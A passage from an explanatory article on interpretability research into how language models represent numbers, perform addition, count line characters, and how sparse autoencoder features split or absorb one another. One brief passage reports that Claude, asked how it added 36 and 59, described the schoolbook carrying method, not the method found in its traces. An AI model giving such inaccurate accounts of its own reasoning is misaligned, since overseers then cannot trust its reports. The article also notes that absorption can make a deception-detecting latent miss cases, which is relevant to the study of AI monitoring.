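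The list does not include a period of 10/3, where sharp, perpendicular features for each last digit would produce a peak as high as the others. The embeddings therefore don't seem to represent the last digit simply as ten separate digits. A feature for odd and even numbers would produce the peak at 2, and features for the remainder after division by 5 would produce the peaks at 5 and 2.5. Together, these features are enough to determine the last digit.

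The same periods appeared in later layers' contributions to the answer. To test whether they affected the answer, Zhou and colleagues filtered the outputs of the attention layers and of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. One filter removed waves with periods longer than about 10, and the other removed the shorter ones, including period 10.

| Filtered layers | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
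|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When the low-frequency waves were removed from the MLPs, the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right, while removing the high-frequency waves from attention led to errors smaller than 6. The low-frequency waves give the approximate size of the answer and the high-frequency ones determine its last digit, much like the decade and digit latents for years.

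The drop without fast waves is unsurprising by itself. A model can distinguish 108 sharply from 109 only if its scores change quickly between neighbouring numbers, and the filter removed all the fast waves, not just the peaks. The errors that are multiples of ten are better evidence, because they show that the fast waves alone can still determine the last digit.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on addition from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, but its embeddings had no such peaks and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from random weights, but with frozen embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretraining on text therefore puts something useful for addition into the embeddings. This may not be the waves, because pretrained embeddings differ from random ones in many other ways.

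Later work found that the waves can be very precise. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe built from sine and cosine waves to identify which integer from 0 to 999 an embedding stands for. Each model has only one embedding per number, so the probe had to recognize numbers it had never seen in training. It did so almost perfectly for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, and scored zero when they shuffled the embeddings. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. That model still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so a model can evidently do arithmetic well without this pattern in its embeddings.

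In Llama 3 1B, the probe incorrectly decoded only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the wave pattern, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. They acknowledge that the test is small, but it is direct evidence that the pattern affects the model's answers.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the same three families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They also trained wave-based probes on activations from ordinary sentences about times, recipes, medicine and arithmetic, which usually recovered over 90% of unseen numbers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer also worked well on the others, except at the first and last layers. Probes trained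 on ordinary sentences also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained only on those prompts did not transfer well to ordinary sentences.

### Peaks in every model

The agreement on frequencies is weaker evidence of shared structure than it looks. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in Transformers, in newer recurrent models such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word embeddings. They also found these peaks in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers use round numbers more often than others.

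They therefore distinguish two results. In what they call spectral convergence, different models develop the same peaks. In geometric convergence, a linear probe can also read a number's remainder modulo T (after division by T) from its embedding. They measure the second with Cohen's κ, which rescales the probe's accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100%:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

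The controlled comparison used several models with a few hundred million parameters, all trained on the same ten billion tokens of educational web text. Each probe was tested on numbers left out of its training, because a probe given embeddings with 1,024 coordinates could usually fit any labelling of 1,000 numbers. For the last digit, κ was 85% for a Transformer and 78% for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model whose memory updates linearly. It was near zero for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM had more total power than the Transformer at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2.

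### Why a peak does not guarantee separability

Fu and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. Suppose T divides N, and group the numbers by their remainder modulo T. Let Φ_T be the total power at frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. At these frequencies the arrow's direction depends only on the remainder, so the transform depends only on the average embedding of each group. The result is

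Φ_T / N = average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average

If Φ_T is zero, all the groups have the same average. Logistic regression, the method Fu and colleagues use, then does no better than chance, because its loss is lowest when it ignores the embedding. No linear rule can separate the groups perfectly, but some can still beat chance, contrary to Fu and colleagues' conclusion that no linear probe can. For example, if 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 have the values 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but the rule "negative means even" is right for four of the six numbers.

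Power at these frequencies also does not guarantee that the groups are separable. Suppose each integer from 0 to 999 gets a random value from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, plus 0.2 if the integer is even or minus 0.2 if it is odd. The expected power at period 2 is 1,000 × 0.2² + 1 = 41, compared with 1 at every other frequency. But the best single threshold identifies odd and even numbers only about 58% of the time, a κ of 16%, because the probe has to classify one number at a time, while the peak comes from averages over 500 numbers.

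If the embedding has 100 such coordinates with independent noise, a probe can add them to average out much of the noise, and the best possible accuracy rises to about 98%. If the noise is the same in all of them, adding them doesn't help, and the best possible accuracy stays at 58%. The expected spectrum has the same shape in both cases, because adding up the powers of the coordinates discards how their noise is related.

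Fu and colleagues' counterexample places each number n on a line at A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋, where ⌊n/T⌋ counts the complete groups of T below n. When B is large, remainders from different groups interleave, and with T = 5 and 25 numbers no linear classifier can exceed 36% accuracy. This proves that Φ_T can be large even when the remainders are not linearly separable. But large power need not produce a visible peak, because the B term also adds power at the neighbouring frequencies. Under the condition used in the proof, the power at period 10 would be only about 1.2 times that of its neighbours.

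The trained LSTM is a more convincing example because its peaks are easy to see. Along the direction that best separates last digits, the LSTM's ratio of between-group to within-group variance was about a hundred times smaller than the Transformer's. The LSTM's embeddings vary so much for other reasons that the last digit is hard to distinguish.

Even for the Transformer, κ was lower for the remainder modulo 5 (64%) than for the last digit (85%), although the last digit determines the remainder. A linear probe that can separate groups cannot always merge them. On a flat ring of ten digits, for example, 3 and 8 lie opposite each other, so no linear probe can put them in one group and still keep the other four pairs apart. A linear probe needs an additional wave with period 5 or 2.5 to read the remainder modulo 5.

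### Which training data make remainders readable

Fu and colleagues then changed the training data of the same Transformer in ways that removed particular kinds of information about numbers.

| Training data | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible to each other | 77.2% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers visible to each other | 53.0% |
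| Only 1 number in each visible stretch of text | 45.0% |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | near 0 |

The spectra were almost the same in all these cases, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce the peaks. Readable remainders require information about where numbers occur. The surrounding words and other nearby numbers both help, but neither accounts for the whole effect. Word2vec, another word-embedding method, reached 29.3% on the same text.

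When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on long additions, the one pretrained on the original text learned faster than the one pretrained on text with randomly replaced numbers. The peaks alone therefore do not explain why pretraining helps with addition. The first model's readable remainders may explain it, but the second model also lacked everything else a model learns from text about individual numbers.

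The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, had a smaller effect. Switching from AdamW, a standard choice, to the newer Muon raised κ for the last digit from 72% to 85% in the Transformer but lowered it from 80% to 77% in Mamba-2. Architecture mattered more. The LSTM stayed near chance with either 4 or 12 layers, but κ rose to 39% when Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The LSTM's failure therefore doesn't seem to come from recurrence itself.

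Larger pretrained models represent more than a number's last digit. Across eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, κ was above 98% for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, which depend only on the last digit. For remainders modulo 7, κ was near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where it was 84%. For remainders modulo 3, Llama-3-8B reached 99.8%, while GPT-2 was at chance. Some models therefore represent more than the peaks shared by all the models indicate.

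### Learning periodic features from addition

Periodic features can also emerge without training on text. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from random weights only on addition, and the result depended on the tokenizer. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, both optimizers produced clear peaks, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the positions of the peaks varied between runs and the probes stayed near chance.

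They argue that the features arise because splitting a number into tokens forces the model to do modular arithmetic. If the last tokens of two numbers are 700 and 600, the last token of the answer is 300, because the thousand carries into the next token. The model must compute (a + b) mod 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. When every sum is below 1,000 and fits in one token, nothing wraps around. A test supports this explanation. On the same six-digit addition task, three-digit tokens produced the features and six-digit tokens did not.

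One of the single-token runs nevertheless learned to add pairs it had not seen in training. Like the OLMo exception, this result suggests that a model can learn addition even when remainders can't be read from its number embeddings.

The number base also matters. Models trained on addition in base 15 developed readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 developed none. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor, so the task splits into two smaller independent ones, while 16 is not. This can't be the whole explanation, because in base 16 whether a sum is odd or even still depends only on whether the two numbers are, so the model could have learned at least that remainder separately.

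### What a periodic latent adds to a spectrum

An ordinary latent applies a threshold to a linear function of the activation, so a latent that fires on numbers ending in 6 and no others is a successful linear test for that digit. Unlike a probe, the SAE learns this test without digit labels. A clean periodic latent is therefore evidence of both linear separability and periodicity, and it identifies which digit is present. A peak at period 10 in the power spectrum is evidence only of periodicity.

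Unlike training an SAE, Fourier analysis also requires someone to first choose a variable and list its values in order. Bhalla and colleagues chose the year as their variable in advance, so the SAE's advantage remains mostly theoretical in that case.

Fourier analysis is better than SAEs at showing the waves. An SAE's ten latents for digits could come from ten perpendicular directions or from a flat ring, and their activity alone doesn't show which. SAEs may also miss weak waves. They are trained to minimize squared error, so a wave with little power contributes little to the loss, even if a probe could read it accurately. Comparing the spectrum of an SAE's reconstructions with that of the original activations would show which periods it loses.

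## Arithmetic and counting with periodic and coarse features

The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. In 36 + 59, 6 + 9 = 15, so the answer ends in 5. If a model also estimates that the answer lies somewhere from 88 to 97, that is enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. The estimate replaces carrying the one, and it can be rough. A model that picks the number ending in 5 closest to its estimate will get 95 from any estimate between 90 and 100.

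Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, seems to add in roughly this way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) worked out how it answers 36 + 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model also uses some of the same latents in other kinds of text.

### Transcoders instead of SAEs

An SAE rebuilds the activation that it receives, so its latents describe what a model represents at one point but not how it got there. Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder, which reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. If aᵢ is the list of latent values at layer i, the prediction for layer ℓ is

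ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

where Dᵢ,ℓ holds the decoder directions from layer i to layer ℓ. Because these latents replace the MLPs' neurons, the input to each one is a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, provided the attention patterns and normalization stay fixed. Researchers can follow those contributions from the prompt to the answer.

The replacement is imperfect. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trace is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku, and the researchers tested such hypotheses by changing Haiku's own activations.

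### Latents on a grid of sums

To see what each latent does, the researchers ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They recorded each latent's value at the equals sign and plotted it on a 100-by-100 grid. Ideal versions of the main latents for 36 + 59 would give these patterns:

| The latent responds when | Pattern on the grid |
|---|---|
| one number is near 57 | one broad stripe |
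| one number ends in 9 | ten thin stripes, ten apart |
| a number near 36 is added to one near 60 | one patch |
| a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 | a lattice of separate points, ten apart |
| the sum is near 92 | one broad diagonal band |
| the sum ends in 5 | thin diagonals, ten apart |
| the sum ends in 95 | two thin diagonals, for 95 and 195 |

The rough path runs from the "near 57" latent through the patch to the "near 92" latent. The last-digit path runs from the "ends in 9" latent through the lattice to the "ends in 5" latent. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision. The paths meet in latents for sums ending in 95 and in the answer itself.

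The patch and the lattice are what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, and they explain why the model needs this middle step. Before the threshold, a latent's input f is a contribution from the first number, plus one from the second, plus a constant. It follows that

f(1 + 4) + f(2 + 3) = f(1 + 3) + f(2 + 4)

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A latent that detected "the sum is 5" directly would therefore also fire on a sum of 4 or 6. The lattice avoids this problem because swapping partners between two of its pairs, such as 36 + 59 and 46 + 69, gives 36 + 69 and 46 + 59, which are pairs of the same kind.

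Lindsey and colleagues say that the lattice latent also responds when the 9 comes first. By the same equation, a latent that fires on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, unless an earlier step has already combined the two numbers. The latent may therefore respond to sums that its label leaves out.

### Switching off one path

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting groups of latents to the negative of their original values. Doing this to the latents for the final 6 of 36 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the latents for "near 92" mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the rough latents instead left the last-digit path largely unchanged.

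The 8 in 98 is what the model would get by adding the remaining 9 to itself. But suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. The answer 98 also doesn't fit a simple window from 88 to 97. The only number in that range that ends in 8 is 88, which is also closer to 92 than 98 is. Ameisen and colleagues think the answer still begins with 9 because of other magnitude signals, and they found latents for numbers that begin with 9. So the rough path probably consists of several overlapping estimates.

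Suppressing the lattice latents spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. This suggests that the remaining signals are precise enough for the last digit to determine the answer, since two numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. But reversing a latent is more drastic than removing it, so the experiments are better evidence that the paths can be separated than of how much each one normally contributes.

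The lattice latent also fires in text with no explicit addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it fires just before the year, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. They also found it active in astronomical tables where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start time ending in 6. When they asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, however, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, rather than the method found in the traces.

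### A helix of numbers

The Anthropic work began with latents. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the waves in number representations. They studied GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and proposed that the activation for a number a is approximately

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

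where the matrix C places these nine functions in the activation space. With one period, this is an ordinary helix, which circles as it moves along a line. With four, the circles share the same line. They chose 2, 5 and 10 because of the peaks in the spectrum, and 100 partly because people count in tens.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a problem such as a′ + b, replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. They compared this with inserting the real activation for a, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial fit with nine terms. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer.

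| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation and does better than the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. The weekday experiments lacked this control. Removing the helix from the activation also hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the order of the numbers, not just a small subspace that identifies them.

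The results for the other tasks support the helix less. In division the polynomial does as well as the helix, so that result gives no reason to prefer periodic features. The result for the last task, where the model only has to repeat a, is the most puzzling. The helix has a different position for every number, so in principle it contains the answer, yet it recovers only 68% of the effect. GPT-J probably copies numbers using something else in the activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also conclude that the helix may miss some structure.

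### Adding angles

If numbers are angles, a model can add them by rotation. Researchers studying small transformers trained on modular addition had already named this the Clock algorithm, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models use a version of it. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
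| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Suppose the model then scores each candidate n by how well its angles match the totals, adding up cos(2π(n − 95)/T) over the four periods. The correct answer, 95, scores 4, while 94 and 96 each score only 1.12. But 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they differ from 95 only on the circle of period 100. The circles with shorter periods determine the last digit and the circle of period 100 gives the rough magnitude, as in Haiku's two paths. If all four periods have equal weight, a little noise could easily make the answer wrong by ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the components with longer periods were larger, which would widen the gap between the score for 95 and the scores for 85 and 105. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same angles on every circle, and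 the straight part of the helix or some other signal must distinguish them.

The algorithm proposed for GPT-J has three stages once the model has represented the numbers as helices. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine functions described the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did, judged by the effect on the answer. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, about 75% of the performance remained.

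They could not find out how the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The identity needs products of the two numbers' coordinates, but a neuron's input is only a sum of those coordinates. The same restriction forces Haiku to use lookup tables. Many neurons together could approximate the products, but nobody has isolated that computation in these models. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think may be due to Llama's different MLP design. The rotation, which is the central step of the Clock algorithm, therefore remains a hypothesis.

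### Many separate rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by studying individual neurons. They examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and argued that models answer arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the logits of answers that fit it. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to properties such as an even first number. The model answers 158 because that number fits more of these rules, or fits them more strongly, than any other.

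In the middle and late MLPs of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons into types of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons of several types that matched a problem reduced accuracy much more. The problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, so its errors did not come from a lack of rules. But the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong.

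The 91% figure depends on generous criteria. A neuron counted as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers. The researchers had also chosen the types of rule by looking at neurons, and they acknowledge that such categories may reflect human habits more than how the model works.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because a neuron that applies a threshold to a wave can behave like a rule. For a sum s, cos(2π(s − 5)/10) is above 0.9 only if s ends in 5. A wave of period 100 centred on 92 is above 0.95 only within five of 92 (or of 192). The rules could therefore describe how individual neurons respond to a helix. If so, knocking out the neurons for one rule would still reduce accuracy on the problems that rule covers, as Nikankin and colleagues found, so their experiment doesn't distinguish between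 the accounts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the model forms a shared representation of the sum before choosing an answer, while a bag of independent rules doesn't require one. The traces of Haiku fall somewhere in between. Ameisen and colleagues found many partial rules working in parallel, in broad agreement with Nikankin and colleagues, but the rules form stages, in which lookup tables feed latents for properties of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues also say that some important latents, such as those for numbers beginning with 95, cannot be described in terms of waves.

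### An addition module in Llama

Evidence for circular representations has since become somewhat stronger in Llama, the model in which the helix for a + b had the least effect. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a Goodfire study, Feucht, Lubana and colleagues (2026) report a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that manipulates circular representations of numbers. In their example, quoted on the blog jmason.ie, Llama represents 17 by its remainders on separate circles: 1 modulo 2, 2 modulo 5, 7 modulo 10 and 17 modulo 100.

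According to DAIR.AI's summary of *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the module adds by rotating these circles, which gives a variant of a residue number system. Such a system identifies a number by its remainders, usually with divisors that have no common factor. For example, the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7 identify every number below 105. In Llama's case, the remainder modulo 100 determines the other three, so the circles with shorter periods help only when there is noise. They then make nearby numbers much easier to tell apart. On a circle of radius 1, 95 and 96 are 0.06 apart at period 100, 0.62 apart at period 10 and 2 apart at period 2.

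According to the same summary, Llama seems to reuse the circuit outside arithmetic. Goodfire opens by asking which month comes six months after August, and suspects that Llama doesn't answer by counting through the months or picturing them in a circle. If Llama converts months to numbers and passes them to this circuit, the month ring might identify the starting month while the addition happens elsewhere. The earlier experiments that moved activations around the month ring would give the same results in either case.

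### Counting the characters in a line

Addition problems with sums up to 198 need an exact answer. A language model also has to count when it continues text with a fixed line width, but the count can be less precise. Suppose the earlier lines stop at 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten, including its space. The word doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. It has to infer all of these quantities because tokens don't come with character counts.

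Gurnee and colleagues studied this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Their dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of latents for several layers. In the early layers, ten latents responded smoothly to the number of characters since the last line break. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and two or three latents were usually active together. Unlike the latents for last digits, each of these covers a single range of counts, and their relative strengths indicate the count.

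Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components contained 95% of the variance. In these six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. The ten latents tile this curve, and reconstructions from them follow it closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this result alone would not have revealed the curve. The R² can be high whether the model stores the count along a single direction or along a curve that moves steadily in one direction while bending in others. The researchers had tried probes before looking at the latents and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know that the model represents the current count and the line width separately.

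### Why the curve ripples

Along the curve, nearby counts have similar directions, counts further apart have negative cosine similarity, and those further still have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and attribute it to the limited number of dimensions. Ideally, each count's direction would be similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all others, but that would take many dimensions. Projecting this arrangement into a few dimensions keeps only its lowest-frequency components, so the similarity oscillates with distance.

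A simplified case shows the effect. Place the counts evenly around a circle, to avoid the complication of two ends, and keep five dimensions: a constant and two pairs of waves, all equally strong. The similarity of two counts separated by an angle θ is then

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

It falls from 1 to zero at 72°, reaches −0.25 near 105°, returns to zero at 144° and rises to 0.2 at 180°. For Haiku's actual curve, waves explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, even though waves do not account for the widening ranges.

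Bending the curve lets the model separate many counts without using very long vectors. If the counts were evenly spaced along a straight ray, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalization, which rescales activations before each layer, would remove most of that difference.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of the previous line at its newline token, on a similar curve. Attention heads then compare this width with the current count. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's activation by another, and attends to the earlier token if the dot product of the results is large. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product therefore peaks when the line is nearly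 full, whatever its width. This wouldn't work if both numbers were stored along a single direction, because their product would grow as either number increased.

One such head is not enough, because the first that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore uses about three heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to the average activations predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

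Interventions support this account. Removing the character-count subspace substantially increased the model's error only where the next token was a newline. In the example with 42 characters, substituting the average for a different count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Some counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. The researchers predicted that these characters could fool the model, and inserting them into ordinary prose did disrupt the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the line break more.

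The count starts as a rough estimate. Attention heads in the first layer in effect multiply the number of tokens since the line break by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and only their sum forms the curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

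These results all come from one closed model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies similar tests to open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. But with only one width, the number of characters so far and the number remaining always add up to 150, so a probe cannot show which of them a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues separated the two by varying the width.

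The character counts also provide a test of whether a manifold takes up more latents as a dictionary grows. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, so the extra latents did not divide it ever more finely. Some latents did split in another way. Of three that covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, one responded at every line width, one responded mainly on long lines, and one responded mainly near the end of a line.

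## Broad and narrow features: splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

Of the Haiku latents that cover roughly the same character counts, one is more general than the others because it responds at every line width. A dictionary can similarly contain a general latent for punctuation and a narrower one for commas. In ordinary SAEs, often only the comma latent fires on a comma, even though commas are also punctuation marks.

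Suppose a small SAE has a single punctuation latent. In a larger SAE, splitting may replace it with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. Absorption leaves the punctuation latent in place but stops it from firing on commas, because the comma latent's decoder direction now includes the punctuation direction. Someone looking at the punctuation latent's strongest examples would see only punctuation marks and probably wouldn't notice that commas were missing. If the latents for every kind of mark absorbed the punctuation direction, the general latent would never fire, and the splitting would be complete.

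### Why the penalty rewards a silent general latent

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that absorption lowers an L1 penalty without increasing the reconstruction error. Let p be the direction for punctuation and c the direction for what is special about commas, with both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is p + c on a comma and p on any other mark. The proof compares SAEs with different degrees of absorption δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

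| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Value on a comma | Value on other marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | p − δc | p | 1 − δ | 1 |
| Comma | c | c + δp | 1 | 0 |

On a comma, the decoder outputs (1 − δ)p + c + δp, which equals p + c for every δ. But the latent values sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ rises. If 10% of tokens are punctuation marks and 4% are commas, the average penalty falls from 0.14λ without absorption to 0.10λ with full absorption.

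Part of this gain comes from letting the comma's decoder vector grow to length √2. If all decoder vectors must have length 1, the comma latent needs a value of 1.41, and absorption still lowers the penalty, but only to 0.117λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places on every comma for a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of them could occur only together with a more common one, the SAE learned full absorption. They then let the strength of the general feature vary slightly, which made the absorption partial:

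| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In the last three rows, the specific latent contributes about 0.78 of the general direction, and the general latent supplies any remainder. The general latent's value is therefore a poor measure of the general feature's strength. A weaker version of this pattern appeared when 5% of the specific feature's occurrences were without the general feature.

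### The first-letter test

Measuring absorption in a language model requires a general concept whose instances are all known. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token. Their prompts give a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and end with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe to read the letter from the activation at "dog", then measured absorption in four steps:

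1. Find the latents that represent the letter, starting with the best one and adding another whenever it raises the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much each latent contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter over the other 25.
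4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The first step also detects splitting. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the letter L had two latents, one for "l" and one for "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting mostly harmless, because both latents are easy to find and their labels are accurate.

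Absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma SAE had a latent for tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for variants of that word did. The second latent's similarity to the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers took the S direction out of this latent before removing it, which is good evidence that the latent had absorbed the S feature.

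About one in nine random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would exceed the 0.025 threshold, so the test depends almost entirely on the size of the effect. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They think the test underestimates absorption, because it ignores general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The test also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

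First letters are an extreme case, since the word "short" always starts with S, while many narrow concepts imply a broader one only most of the time. But Dalili and Mahdavi tested GPT-2 and found higher absorption rates for families such as weekdays and colours than for first letters.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. Allowing more active latents did not solve the problem, because the first-letter latents then fired on many tokens that start with other letters. Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent as a detector, since a latent for deception, for example, could look right in all its top examples and still miss an arbitrary set of cases.

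### Do larger dictionaries find new features?

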